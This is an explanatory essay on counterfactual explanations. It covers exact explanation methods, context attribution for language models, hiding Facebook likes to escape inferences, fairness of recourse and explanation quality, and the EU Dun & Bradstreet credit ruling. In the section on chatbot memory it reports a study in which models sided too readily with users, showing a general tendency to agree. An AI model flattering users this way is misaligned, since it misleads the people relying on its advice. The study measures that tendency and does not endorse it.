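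Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, and it succeeded every time. It took an average of 2.1 seconds for ensembles of decision trees and 0.3 seconds for neural networks, and typically changed only one feature. An average of 58% of the features could take any value for the tree ensembles, compared with only 17% for the networks. About a fifth of the explanations for the networks guaranteed nothing beyond the single altered case.

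For the tree ensembles, they also tried to list every closest case with a different decision. The search hit the five-minute limit on 428 predictions, and one of the completed lists contained 17,697 cases.

These results show that exact methods can be practical for the kind of model a small lender might use. But the largest network had only 1,121 parameters, and no dataset had more than 60 features. The guarantee also covers unrealistic combinations of values, so some features may have to stay fixed only because of cases that never occur.

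### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Hardness results describe the worst case. The proofs use networks that encode logical puzzles, and a bank has no reason to train such a network. Artelt and colleagues say that heuristics, which search without guaranteeing the best answer, often find useful explanations, and they call for more research on average cases.

Short sets are also easy to find by brute force. A user with 216 liked pages has only 23,220 pairs of pages, which a fast model can check in seconds. Many real cases may be this easy, since the best-first search usually found short sets. In the experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, a popular heuristic called DiCE found a valid change for all but one of the tree ensembles' predictions. DiCE changed 2.3 features on average, compared with 2.0 for the formal method.

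Programs that solve 3-SAT and related problems are useful in practice even though the problems are NP-complete. An algorithm with better worst-case performance does not necessarily perform better in everyday use. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that the algorithm behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis will never beat the standard practical method.

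This reply is convincing for someone who wants one valid explanation, because running the model confirms that a set reverses the decision, regardless of how the tester found it. It is weaker when the search fails or returns 30 features, since nobody knows whether a shorter set exists. It also doesn't help an auditor who needs to show that no short explanation includes a forbidden feature. Artelt and colleagues suggest that some types of model may be unsuitable where exact explanations are essential.

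Another option is to train a network to produce its own explanations. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* gives the network a second output, which selects a set of features. During training, the network runs again with the other features replaced, and the loss penalises wrong predictions, changes in the prediction on this second run, and large sets. This makes explanations much faster to produce, but the sets may not be the smallest possible. An auditor also can't use the method on a model that is already in service.

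### Saving runs of a language model

A credit model can make thousands of predictions in a second, but each run of a large language model takes much more computation. Even a leave-one-out test becomes impractical for long prompts, because it needs a separate run for each piece of text it leaves out.

ContextCite spreads a limited number of runs over many pieces at once. It removes random combinations of passages or sentences and measures how probable the original answer remains. Let xᵢ be 1 if piece i is present and 0 if it is not, and let v be the measured result. ContextCite then looks for the weights w that minimise

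Σ (v − w₀ − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where the first sum runs over the tested combinations. This is a lasso, and its penalty λ sets most weights to exactly zero. If only a few pieces matter, a tester can identify them with far fewer runs than there are pieces.

The drawback of a linear fit is that it assumes effects add up. In the example of the two passages about the bridge, a linear fit without the penalty gives each passage a weight equal to its Shapley value, so it credits both duplicates. But it predicts a probability of 0.73 when only one passage is present, and the true figure is 0.94.

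ContextCite can also perform poorly when runs are scarce. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) compare it with their own method, CAMAB. CAMAB also assumes that effects add up, but it uses the results so far to choose the next combination of pieces, favoring combinations that seem to support the answer. They tested the methods with 40 runs per question on a set of questions that require several facts, then removed the three highest-ranked pieces. The average log-probability of the answer's words fell by 0.68 with CAMAB's ranking, 0.61 with SHAP's, 0.59 with ContextCite's and 0.06 with a random one.

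For 200 of these questions, people had marked the sentences that supported the answer. CAMAB's top-ranked sentence was one of the marked sentences 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can settle too early on the wrong pieces, and that other methods may do better when the number of runs isn't tightly limited.

AttriBoT reduces the computation needed for the leave-one-out test in three ways, which *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists as caching, hierarchical attribution and proxy models. Caching stores the model's intermediate results, so when the tester removes the eighth of ten passages, the model can reuse its work on the first seven. This doesn't change the answer. Hierarchical attribution tests large blocks of text first, then tests individual sentences only in the blocks that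 matter. It can miss a block in which one sentence supports the answer and another opposes it, because their effects cancel. A proxy model is a smaller model used in place of the real one. It takes less computation to run, but it may rely on different evidence.

These shortcuts come with no general guarantee of accuracy. Liaw and colleagues provide one for leave-one-out effects. They give each word or word fragment a dial w that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted), so that the output becomes a smooth function of n dials. Their algorithm has three main steps:

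1. Compute the slope of the output with respect to every dial at once, using backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. This gives a first estimate of each deletion's effect.
2. Correct the estimates for curvature and interactions by measuring how the slopes change when all the dials move together in random directions.
3. Delete the words whose estimates seem least reliable one at a time, and record the exact results.

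To estimate all n effects with an error proportional to ε, the algorithm needs a number of model calls proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε,

or n calls if that is fewer. The length of the prompt doesn't appear in the formula. Leaving aside the constant factor, an ε of 0.01 requires about 215 calls, whether the prompt has ten thousand words or a million. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of calls.

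Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses functions in which words interact only in pairs, so the limit applies even when no interaction involves more than two words.

The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which requires the function's higher-order terms to shrink quickly. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, behaved in a way consistent with this condition, but that doesn't establish that larger models meet it. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run, because it has to compute slopes and how they change. This requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

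The algorithm is also no better than the leave-one-out test at detecting redundant evidence. In the bridge example, it would correctly estimate that deleting either passage alone has almost no effect, so it would not show that the answer depends on the pair.

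## Why the same test gives different results for different users

Suppose a company shows an advertisement to everyone who scores 5 or more, and two users both score 10. The first has liked one page worth 6 points and four pages worth 1 point each. The second has liked ten pages worth 1 point each. If the first user hides the 6-point page, the score falls to 4 and the advertisement stops. The second has to hide six pages to get the same result.

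The model, the threshold and the test are the same for both users, and only the distribution of their evidence differs. When the score is a sum of page effects, the number of pages a user has to hide is the smallest k for which

s − (β₁ + β₂ + … + βₖ) < t,

where s is the user's score, t is the threshold, and β₁, β₂ and so on are the effects of the user's pages, largest first. This number grows as the score rises above the threshold, and it shrinks when a few pages supply most of the score.

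The second user must hide more pages but can choose which ones. Hiding any six of the ten works, which makes 210 irreducible sets, so this user can keep any four pages visible. The first user has only one irreducible set. If the 6-point page belongs to their church or employer, they can't avoid the advertisement while keeping that page visible, whatever else they hide.

### Hiding pages from Facebook's predictions

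Researchers call this kind of hiding "cloaking". Chen and colleagues, who introduced the term "evidence counterfactual", measured how much cloaking real people would have to do. Their data came from 164,883 Americans who had used a Facebook application called myPersonality and agreed to share their records. The researchers used the pages these people had liked to infer 23 characteristics, including sex, religion, sexual orientation, drug use and IQ.

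For each characteristic, they compressed the pages into 100 combined variables and fitted a logistic regression to them. The score was still a weighted sum of pages, so each page had a fixed effect. They treated the 10% of users with the highest scores as targeted, then removed each targeted user's pages in order of effect, without retraining the model, until the score fell below the cut-off.

Users had to hide 7.5 pages on average, or about 2% to 4% of the pages they had liked. The table gives the average for some of the characteristics. Its last column gives the results for a different type of model, naive Bayes.

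| Inference | All targeted users | Correct inferences | Wrong inferences | All, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is lesbian | 3.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 15.5 |
| Is gay | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 17.8 |
| IQ of 130 or more | 6.6 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 21.9 |
| IQ below 90 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Is female | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 320.7 |
| Is Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 | 31.1 |
| Uses drugs | 12.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 20.5 |
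| Is single | 13.7 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 101.7 |
| Average of all 23 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 50.6 |

Correct inferences were harder to cloak than wrong ones for 20 of the 23 characteristics. Someone who really has a characteristic tends to like many pages that reflect it, while a wrongly targeted user may have crossed the cut-off because of a few misleading pages. Cloaking was also generally easier in a randomised comparison, where the pages had no real connection with the characteristic.

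High IQ shows the reverse pattern. The figures in the table imply that about 19% of the people the model targeted for a high IQ had one. Only 4,540 users had an IQ score on record, so the average for correct inferences is based on few people, and chance may explain part of the difference.

### How naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice

With naive Bayes, the average number of pages rose from 7.5 to 50.6. This type of model starts from how common the characteristic is, then adds a separate term for each page the user has liked:

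log [ P(page | characteristic) / P(page | no characteristic) ].

The sum is correct if, among people who share the characteristic, liking one page is unrelated to liking another. But likes are often related. Suppose a singer has ten fan pages, anyone who likes one likes all ten, and together they provide 6 points of evidence. A logistic regression fits all its weights together, so it can give each page 0.6 points. A fan then scores 6 and can get below a threshold of 5 by hiding two pages. Naive Bayes calculates each weight separately, so each page gets the full 6 points. The fan then scores 60 and has to hide all ten pages, because any one page is enough to reach the threshold.

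In the Facebook study, the cut-off would also rise, because the company always targets the top 10%, but people with many overlapping pages would still be far above it. Changing the model probably also affected who was targeted. The users in the data on sex had liked 209 pages on average, yet those naive Bayes targeted as female had to hide 321. Users can only hide pages they have liked, so these users must have been unusually active.

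The increase was very uneven. Escaping the inference of an IQ below 90 took hardly more effort than before. Naive Bayes was only slightly less accurate than logistic regression, so Chen and colleagues point out that a company could use it to make cloaking much harder without restricting its users.

### What the averages conceal

The average for "is Muslim" is 11.7 pages, but almost no user needed to hide close to that many. The average combines two groups: about 35% of the targeted users were Muslim and needed to hide about 28 pages on average, while the rest needed to hide about three. Users within each group may also differ as much as the two in the opening example, whose average is 3.5 pages.

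Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two users their model rated as very likely to be gay. Removing fewer than ten pages sharply lowered one user's probability but barely changed the other's. General advice to hide eight pages would make the first user hide more than necessary and leave the second exposed. A company with a linear model doesn't need to give such advice, because it can calculate the right number for each person almost instantly.

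The same variety makes it hard to protect everyone with a single list of forbidden pages. Fewer than 5% of the users an earlier model classified as homosexual had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay". Facebook has tried a similar approach with the categories it sells to advertisers. In 2022 it removed "Hispanic Culture" but kept "Spanish Language".

### Hiding whole topics

*The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, Matz and colleagues, 2023) describes both of these examples and also studies the problem that people keep liking new pages. A user who hides the smallest possible set of pages is often only just below the threshold. Both users in the opening example end with a score of 4, so liking one more page worth 1 point would make either a target again.

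The researchers used a larger version of the same Facebook data and targeted users with the top 5% of scores. They hid a random half of each person's Likes, trained a model on the rest, and found a set of pages for each targeted user to cloak. Then they gradually put back the other half, as if the person had liked those pages later.

One user, called John Smith, starts with 88 Likes and a score of 0.161, which is above the 0.148 cut-off for being targeted as a Republican. Hiding "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A" lowers his score to 0.140. By the time he has 175 Likes, the cut-off has risen to 0.194, but his score is 0.225 even with those two pages hidden, so he is targeted again.

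The proposed remedy is to hide topics. A statistical method sorts the pages into 50 groups by which ones the same people tend to like. "Conservative" falls into a group about right-wing politics and "Chick-fil-A" into one about Christianity. John hides both groups, including any pages in them that he likes in future, and his later score is only 0.126.

Across the whole dataset, cloaking topics protected people for much longer than cloaking individual pages. Of the people who cloaked individual pages to prevent the inference that they were male, only 57.6% were still protected after their Likes had grown by 10%, and 21.5% after their Likes had doubled. When people cloaked topics instead, 86.6% were still protected after the doubling. Cloaking individual pages also protected correctly classified people for less time than wrongly classified ones, but this difference almost disappeared with topics.

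Two other approaches worked less well. Hiding pages by Facebook's own categories, such as "Public Figure", hid more pages and gave less protection. Hiding enough pages to get below the top 10%, instead of just below the top 5%, helped at first, but the benefit faded quickly because it did not cover future Likes.

If John hides topics instead of individual pages, 149 of his 175 Likes remain visible instead of 173. The company then knows less about him for purposes he may welcome, such as recommending music. The researchers measured this loss by predicting users' personality traits from what remained visible. Hiding topics reduced accuracy more than hiding individual pages did, but the reduction was usually small.

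The data had no dates, so the experiment assumes that people's tastes stay the same. Results for someone who leaves a church or changes party might be better or worse than these figures suggest.

### Unequal effort

Some of the differences between users are associated with sex, race or age. Researchers have compared such groups by how much effort it takes to change a decision, how accurate the explanations people receive are, and how an explanation affects its reader. The studies of effort mostly use counterfactuals that change feature values, as in Wachter and colleagues' loan example, and measure how large the changes have to be.

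*Explain it in the Same Way!* (Artelt and Hammer, 2022) compared the median size of the change for two groups in each of three datasets. The medians for men and women were similar in the data on credit cards and law school admissions. In data on crime rates in American communities, divided by race, the medians were 1.75 and 1.20 for a logistic regression and 1.52 and 1.06 for a decision tree. Because the crime data describes communities rather than people seeking a decision, this gap is only indirect evidence about individuals.

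They also tried to close the gaps without changing the model. Their method picks a difficulty value at random from the group with the harder explanations and penalises any new explanation that is easier. For the logistic regression on the crime data, this reduced the gap from 0.55 to 0.15, but the median difficulties rose to 2.06 and 1.91, so both groups received harder advice. The same happened in 14 of their 18 tests. This does not seem to help anyone. An applicant who could get a loan by earning $100 more a month is worse off if the bank recommends $300 to narrow the gap, and the people with the hardest task gain nothing.

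Making a model's decisions fairer doesn't necessarily make the effort more equal. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested this on five datasets about credit and income, with three types of model and three ways of searching for counterfactuals. They compared 3,357 counterfactuals and measured the extra effort for the disadvantaged group as

max(0, average effort of the disadvantaged group − average effort of the other group).

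One common correction gives some training cases more weight to balance the outcomes of the two groups. In home-loan data, it made a logistic regression equally likely to approve creditworthy people with short and long credit histories. But across all the tests, the average gap in the size of the required change rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Another correction, which repeats or drops training cases near the decision boundary, made approval rates more equal and reduced some of the gaps in effort.

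These gaps are small. The distance measure runs from 0 to 1, so 0.0121 is about 1% of the largest possible change. The formula also counts only gaps that go against the disadvantaged group, so chance differences add to the total and never cancel out. One dataset had just 14 refused applicants in that group.

The search method made a clearer difference. Results were most unequal when the search looked for the most similar approved person in the data, and almost equal when it could construct new cases. The researchers suggest that the first method penalises groups with few approved examples because the nearest one is likely to be further away. If so, part of the extra effort these groups face comes from the explanation rather than the lender's model, and a better search could remove that part without making anyone else's advice harder to follow.

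Cavus and Yardimci found no significant difference between types of model, but this does not necessarily contradict the Facebook results. They measured the gap between two groups, while Chen and colleagues measured total effort, and changing the model can multiply everyone's effort without widening the gap. Five datasets are also too few to rule out a difference.

### Unequal accuracy

An explanation that requires little effort can still be wrong. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant facts, such as the name of the hospital. The explanations for male patients reveal this, so doctors rightly distrust the model, but the explanations for female patients wrongly cite fever and heart rate, so doctors accept the model's mistakes. Women then receive worse care, even if the model is equally bad for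 both sexes.

The researchers looked for such differences in six methods that weight features by importance, including SHAP and LIME. They used data on credit, school performance and criminal reoffending, and compared men with women or racial groups with each other. One accuracy test adds a little random noise to every feature except the five the explanation ranks highest. If the prediction changes a lot, the explanation has missed something important. Other tests checked whether similar people receive similar explanations, whether repeating the calculation gives the same result, and how many features an explanation contains.

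Of 162 comparisons, 18.5% showed a statistically significant difference between groups, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The rate was 30.6% for the noise test, but only one of 36 comparisons showed a difference when the researchers repeated the calculation. Integrated Gradients and SHAP had the highest rates, at 33.3% and 29.6%.

This is reasonable evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how serious it is. Many of the comparisons share the same data and models, so they are not independent. A statistically significant difference may also be too small to affect a doctor's judgement. The researchers also conclude that complex models are more prone to the problem, but the support for this is weak. On the noise test, 7 of the 11 significant differences came from neural networks and 4 from logistic regressions.

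Removal tests have the advantage of being equally accurate for every user, because the company can check each result by running the model. For example, it can hide six pages from the model and confirm that the advertisement stops. The replacement values can still introduce inaccuracy. If a bank replaces a missing income with the average for all applicants, that value is more typical of some groups than others.

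### Unequal effects on the reader

Even accurate explanations can affect people differently. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 people recruited online to act as content moderators. Each person read 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people and decided whether each one was. Some saw no explanation, some saw the most important words highlighted, and the rest saw a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier would not have flagged.

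Participants rated six negative feelings on five-point scales before and after the task. Among those who saw the edited tweets, the total rose by 4.11 points for Asian participants and 1.74 for the others. The groups did not differ significantly in the other two conditions. Non-Asian participants also took about 36% longer with the edited tweets than Asian participants did. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could save money by giving hateful posts to moderators from the targeted minority, who work faster but suffer more.

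The content of the edits may explain part of the result. One edit only deleted the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" from a tweet that called Chinese people losers. It was a correct counterfactual, because the classifier no longer flagged the tweet, but the reader saw an insult that the system classed as acceptable. The evidence is also fairly weak, because the difference in discomfort only just reached statistical significance in a study that made many comparisons, and the researchers wrote the edits themselves because the automatic ones were poor.

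The readers in this experiment judged other people's posts, so it did not test how people feel about explanations of decisions about themselves. A person may be relieved to learn that hiding three pages would stop a false inference, but someone who learns they would have to hide 28 pages to conceal their religion may not be.

### When a difference is justified

Equal explanations are not always better. Dai and colleagues argue that a difference in the number of features may reflect the model's behaviour. If a model uses more information to judge one group, its explanations for that group should be longer, and shortening them would make them less accurate. Similarly, in the opening example, a company that told both users to hide one page would treat them alike but give the second user false advice.

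Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, propose a rule for separating acceptable differences from unacceptable ones. Let E be the explanation, R the features that are relevant to the task, and A the protected attribute, such as race. Explanations are fair if

P(E | R = r, A = a) = P(E | R = r, A = b)

for all values r of the relevant features and any two groups a and b. People who are alike in every relevant way should therefore receive the same kinds of explanation, whatever their group, but people who differ in relevant ways may receive different ones.

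Under this rule, the two users in the example have no complaint, because they have liked different pages. It is harder to decide which features are relevant, and the formula can't determine this. For example, women may have shorter employment records because they have more often taken time off to care for children. If a lender uses length of employment and it counts as relevant, the rule permits a longer list of changes for women.

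Popoola and Sheppard add that people should be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it, and they report that no existing measure captures this.

On Facebook, a gay man who has liked many pages popular with gay men must hide more likes to avoid being inferred gay than a straight man who has liked two or three, because the model has more evidence about him. It is accurate to tell him this, but the case is difficult because he also has more to lose. Goethals and colleagues note that in countries where homosexuality is illegal, such an inference could amount to a death sentence. The extra evidence explains why he must hide more, but it doesn't make the burden fair, and the company could reduce that burden by choosing a different model or by letting him hide a whole topic.

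### Removing what a chatbot knows about its user

Chatbots now store facts about their users and use them in later conversations, so two users can get different answers to the same question. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to study this with real people, who share what ChatGPT has stored about them and ask it 13 set questions. In other studies, researchers add, remove or swap the stored facts.

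In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user profile, records of earlier conversations, both, or neither. The profiles came partly from Reddit posts and included age, health, job and preferences. In one experiment, the models answered 100 requests for advice from 50 users. The table shows the average share of useful options for each user that the models mentioned.

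| Model | No user information | Profile only | Conversations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5% | 46.9% | 85.1% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 34.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.9% | 36.4% | 37.2% | 38.1% |

How much a user has to delete to get the wider range of options back depends on the model. With GPT-5.4-mini, deleting the profile is enough. With Llama 3.1 8B, the user has to delete both the profile and the conversations. Deleting only one changes almost nothing, because the other is enough to narrow the answers. The same test can be run on newer models.

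The omitted options also varied with the user's sex, age and physical health. Wang and colleagues interpret this as an effect of those attributes. However, they compared different users, and someone who differs in age may also differ in job and health. To isolate the effect of age, they would have to change only the age in a single profile.

When the researchers reversed a stated preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the responses switched to the opposite side. In a separate test, they repeated 1,000 requests on which a model had sided too readily with the user, using 20 different sets of user information. Only 5.5% of the cases depended on a specific profile, while 57.8% showed a general tendency to agree. For many users, then, no particular fact about them is responsible for the flattery. Hiding a preference may change what the model agrees with, but the model may still tend to agree.

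Asking a model to disregard the information worked less well than withholding it. When the researchers told GPT-5.4-mini to first consider whether it needed the profile and conversations, the share of useful options rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when they withheld both. People may still prefer the narrower answers. The researchers found that changes in the models' behaviour often had little to do with how useful people found the responses.

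*ConMem* (2026) describes a test that compares a model's answer with a single memory to its answer with none, then classifies the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. Because answers vary between runs, the method evaluates their quality separately from whether the memory caused the difference. The test shows the effect of a memory on its own, so it may be misleading for a chatbot with hundreds of memories. Deleting that one memory might change nothing there because others contain the same information.

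Swapping a fact has a different weakness. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) examines language models that play the part of a described person, as they do in market research. Changing only the person's attitude to risk can also change the model's choice of colour for a phone case. Models have learned which traits tend to go together, so a new value for one trait also alters what they infer about the others. We therefore can't attribute the difference between the two answers to the swapped fact alone.

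Hiding one fact could change a chatbot's answers more for some users than for others. If a user has stated only their age, the model may have inferred much else from it, so hiding it could change the answers in ways that seem unrelated to age. The model has little left to infer about a user who has also stated their job and income, so hiding any one of these facts may do little more than remove that fact.

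### What EU law promises

In the European Union, people affected by some automated decisions have a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerns a woman called CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

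The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

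The Court then says the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the outcome, which is close to a counterfactual test. The Court leaves that choice to the national court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, likewise says only that such information could be appropriate.

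Lawyers' reactions to this passage have been mixed. A commentary by CDBF, a Swiss website on banking and financial law, calls it a good method. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, read it as the Court's preferred solution but doubt that it helps consumers. If only the company has access to the model, it can choose the variations that make it look good, so they want a neutral body to produce the explanations. They also regret that people can't demand the formula, because experts could have explained it to them.

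The passage works well for someone like the first user in the opening example, who needs to learn about only one page. How much it helps the second user is less clear. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet's description was accurate, CK's score was based on five facts worth one point each, and she was three points short. A company that varied one fact at a time could truthfully report for each fact that a different value would not have changed the refusal. CK might conclude that none of the facts mattered, even though together they led to the refusal.

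The judgment doesn't require the company to vary one fact at a time. It refers to "the personal data", which could include several facts at once, and the Court says that a company has a duty to explain even when its system is complex. CK could therefore argue that five reports of no effect are not meaningful information, and that the company should tell her that any three of the facts would have been enough. But the Court doesn't say how many combinations a company has to try or what values it should substitute, so national courts will have to decide this.

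The result may also be the score rather than the refusal, since the Court describes a credit profile as a result in its own right. If the result is the score, the company would have to tell CK that each fact could have raised her score by one point, which is much more useful to her. To know that she needed three of these facts, she would also have to learn the operator's minimum score, but the operator's decision was not part of the proceedings, as Langenbucher and Bauer point out.

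The right also covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A refused phone contract led to this case, but many targeted advertisements probably don't qualify. So a Facebook user who has to hide 28 pages to conceal their religion from advertisers may have no right under this provision to learn which pages they are.
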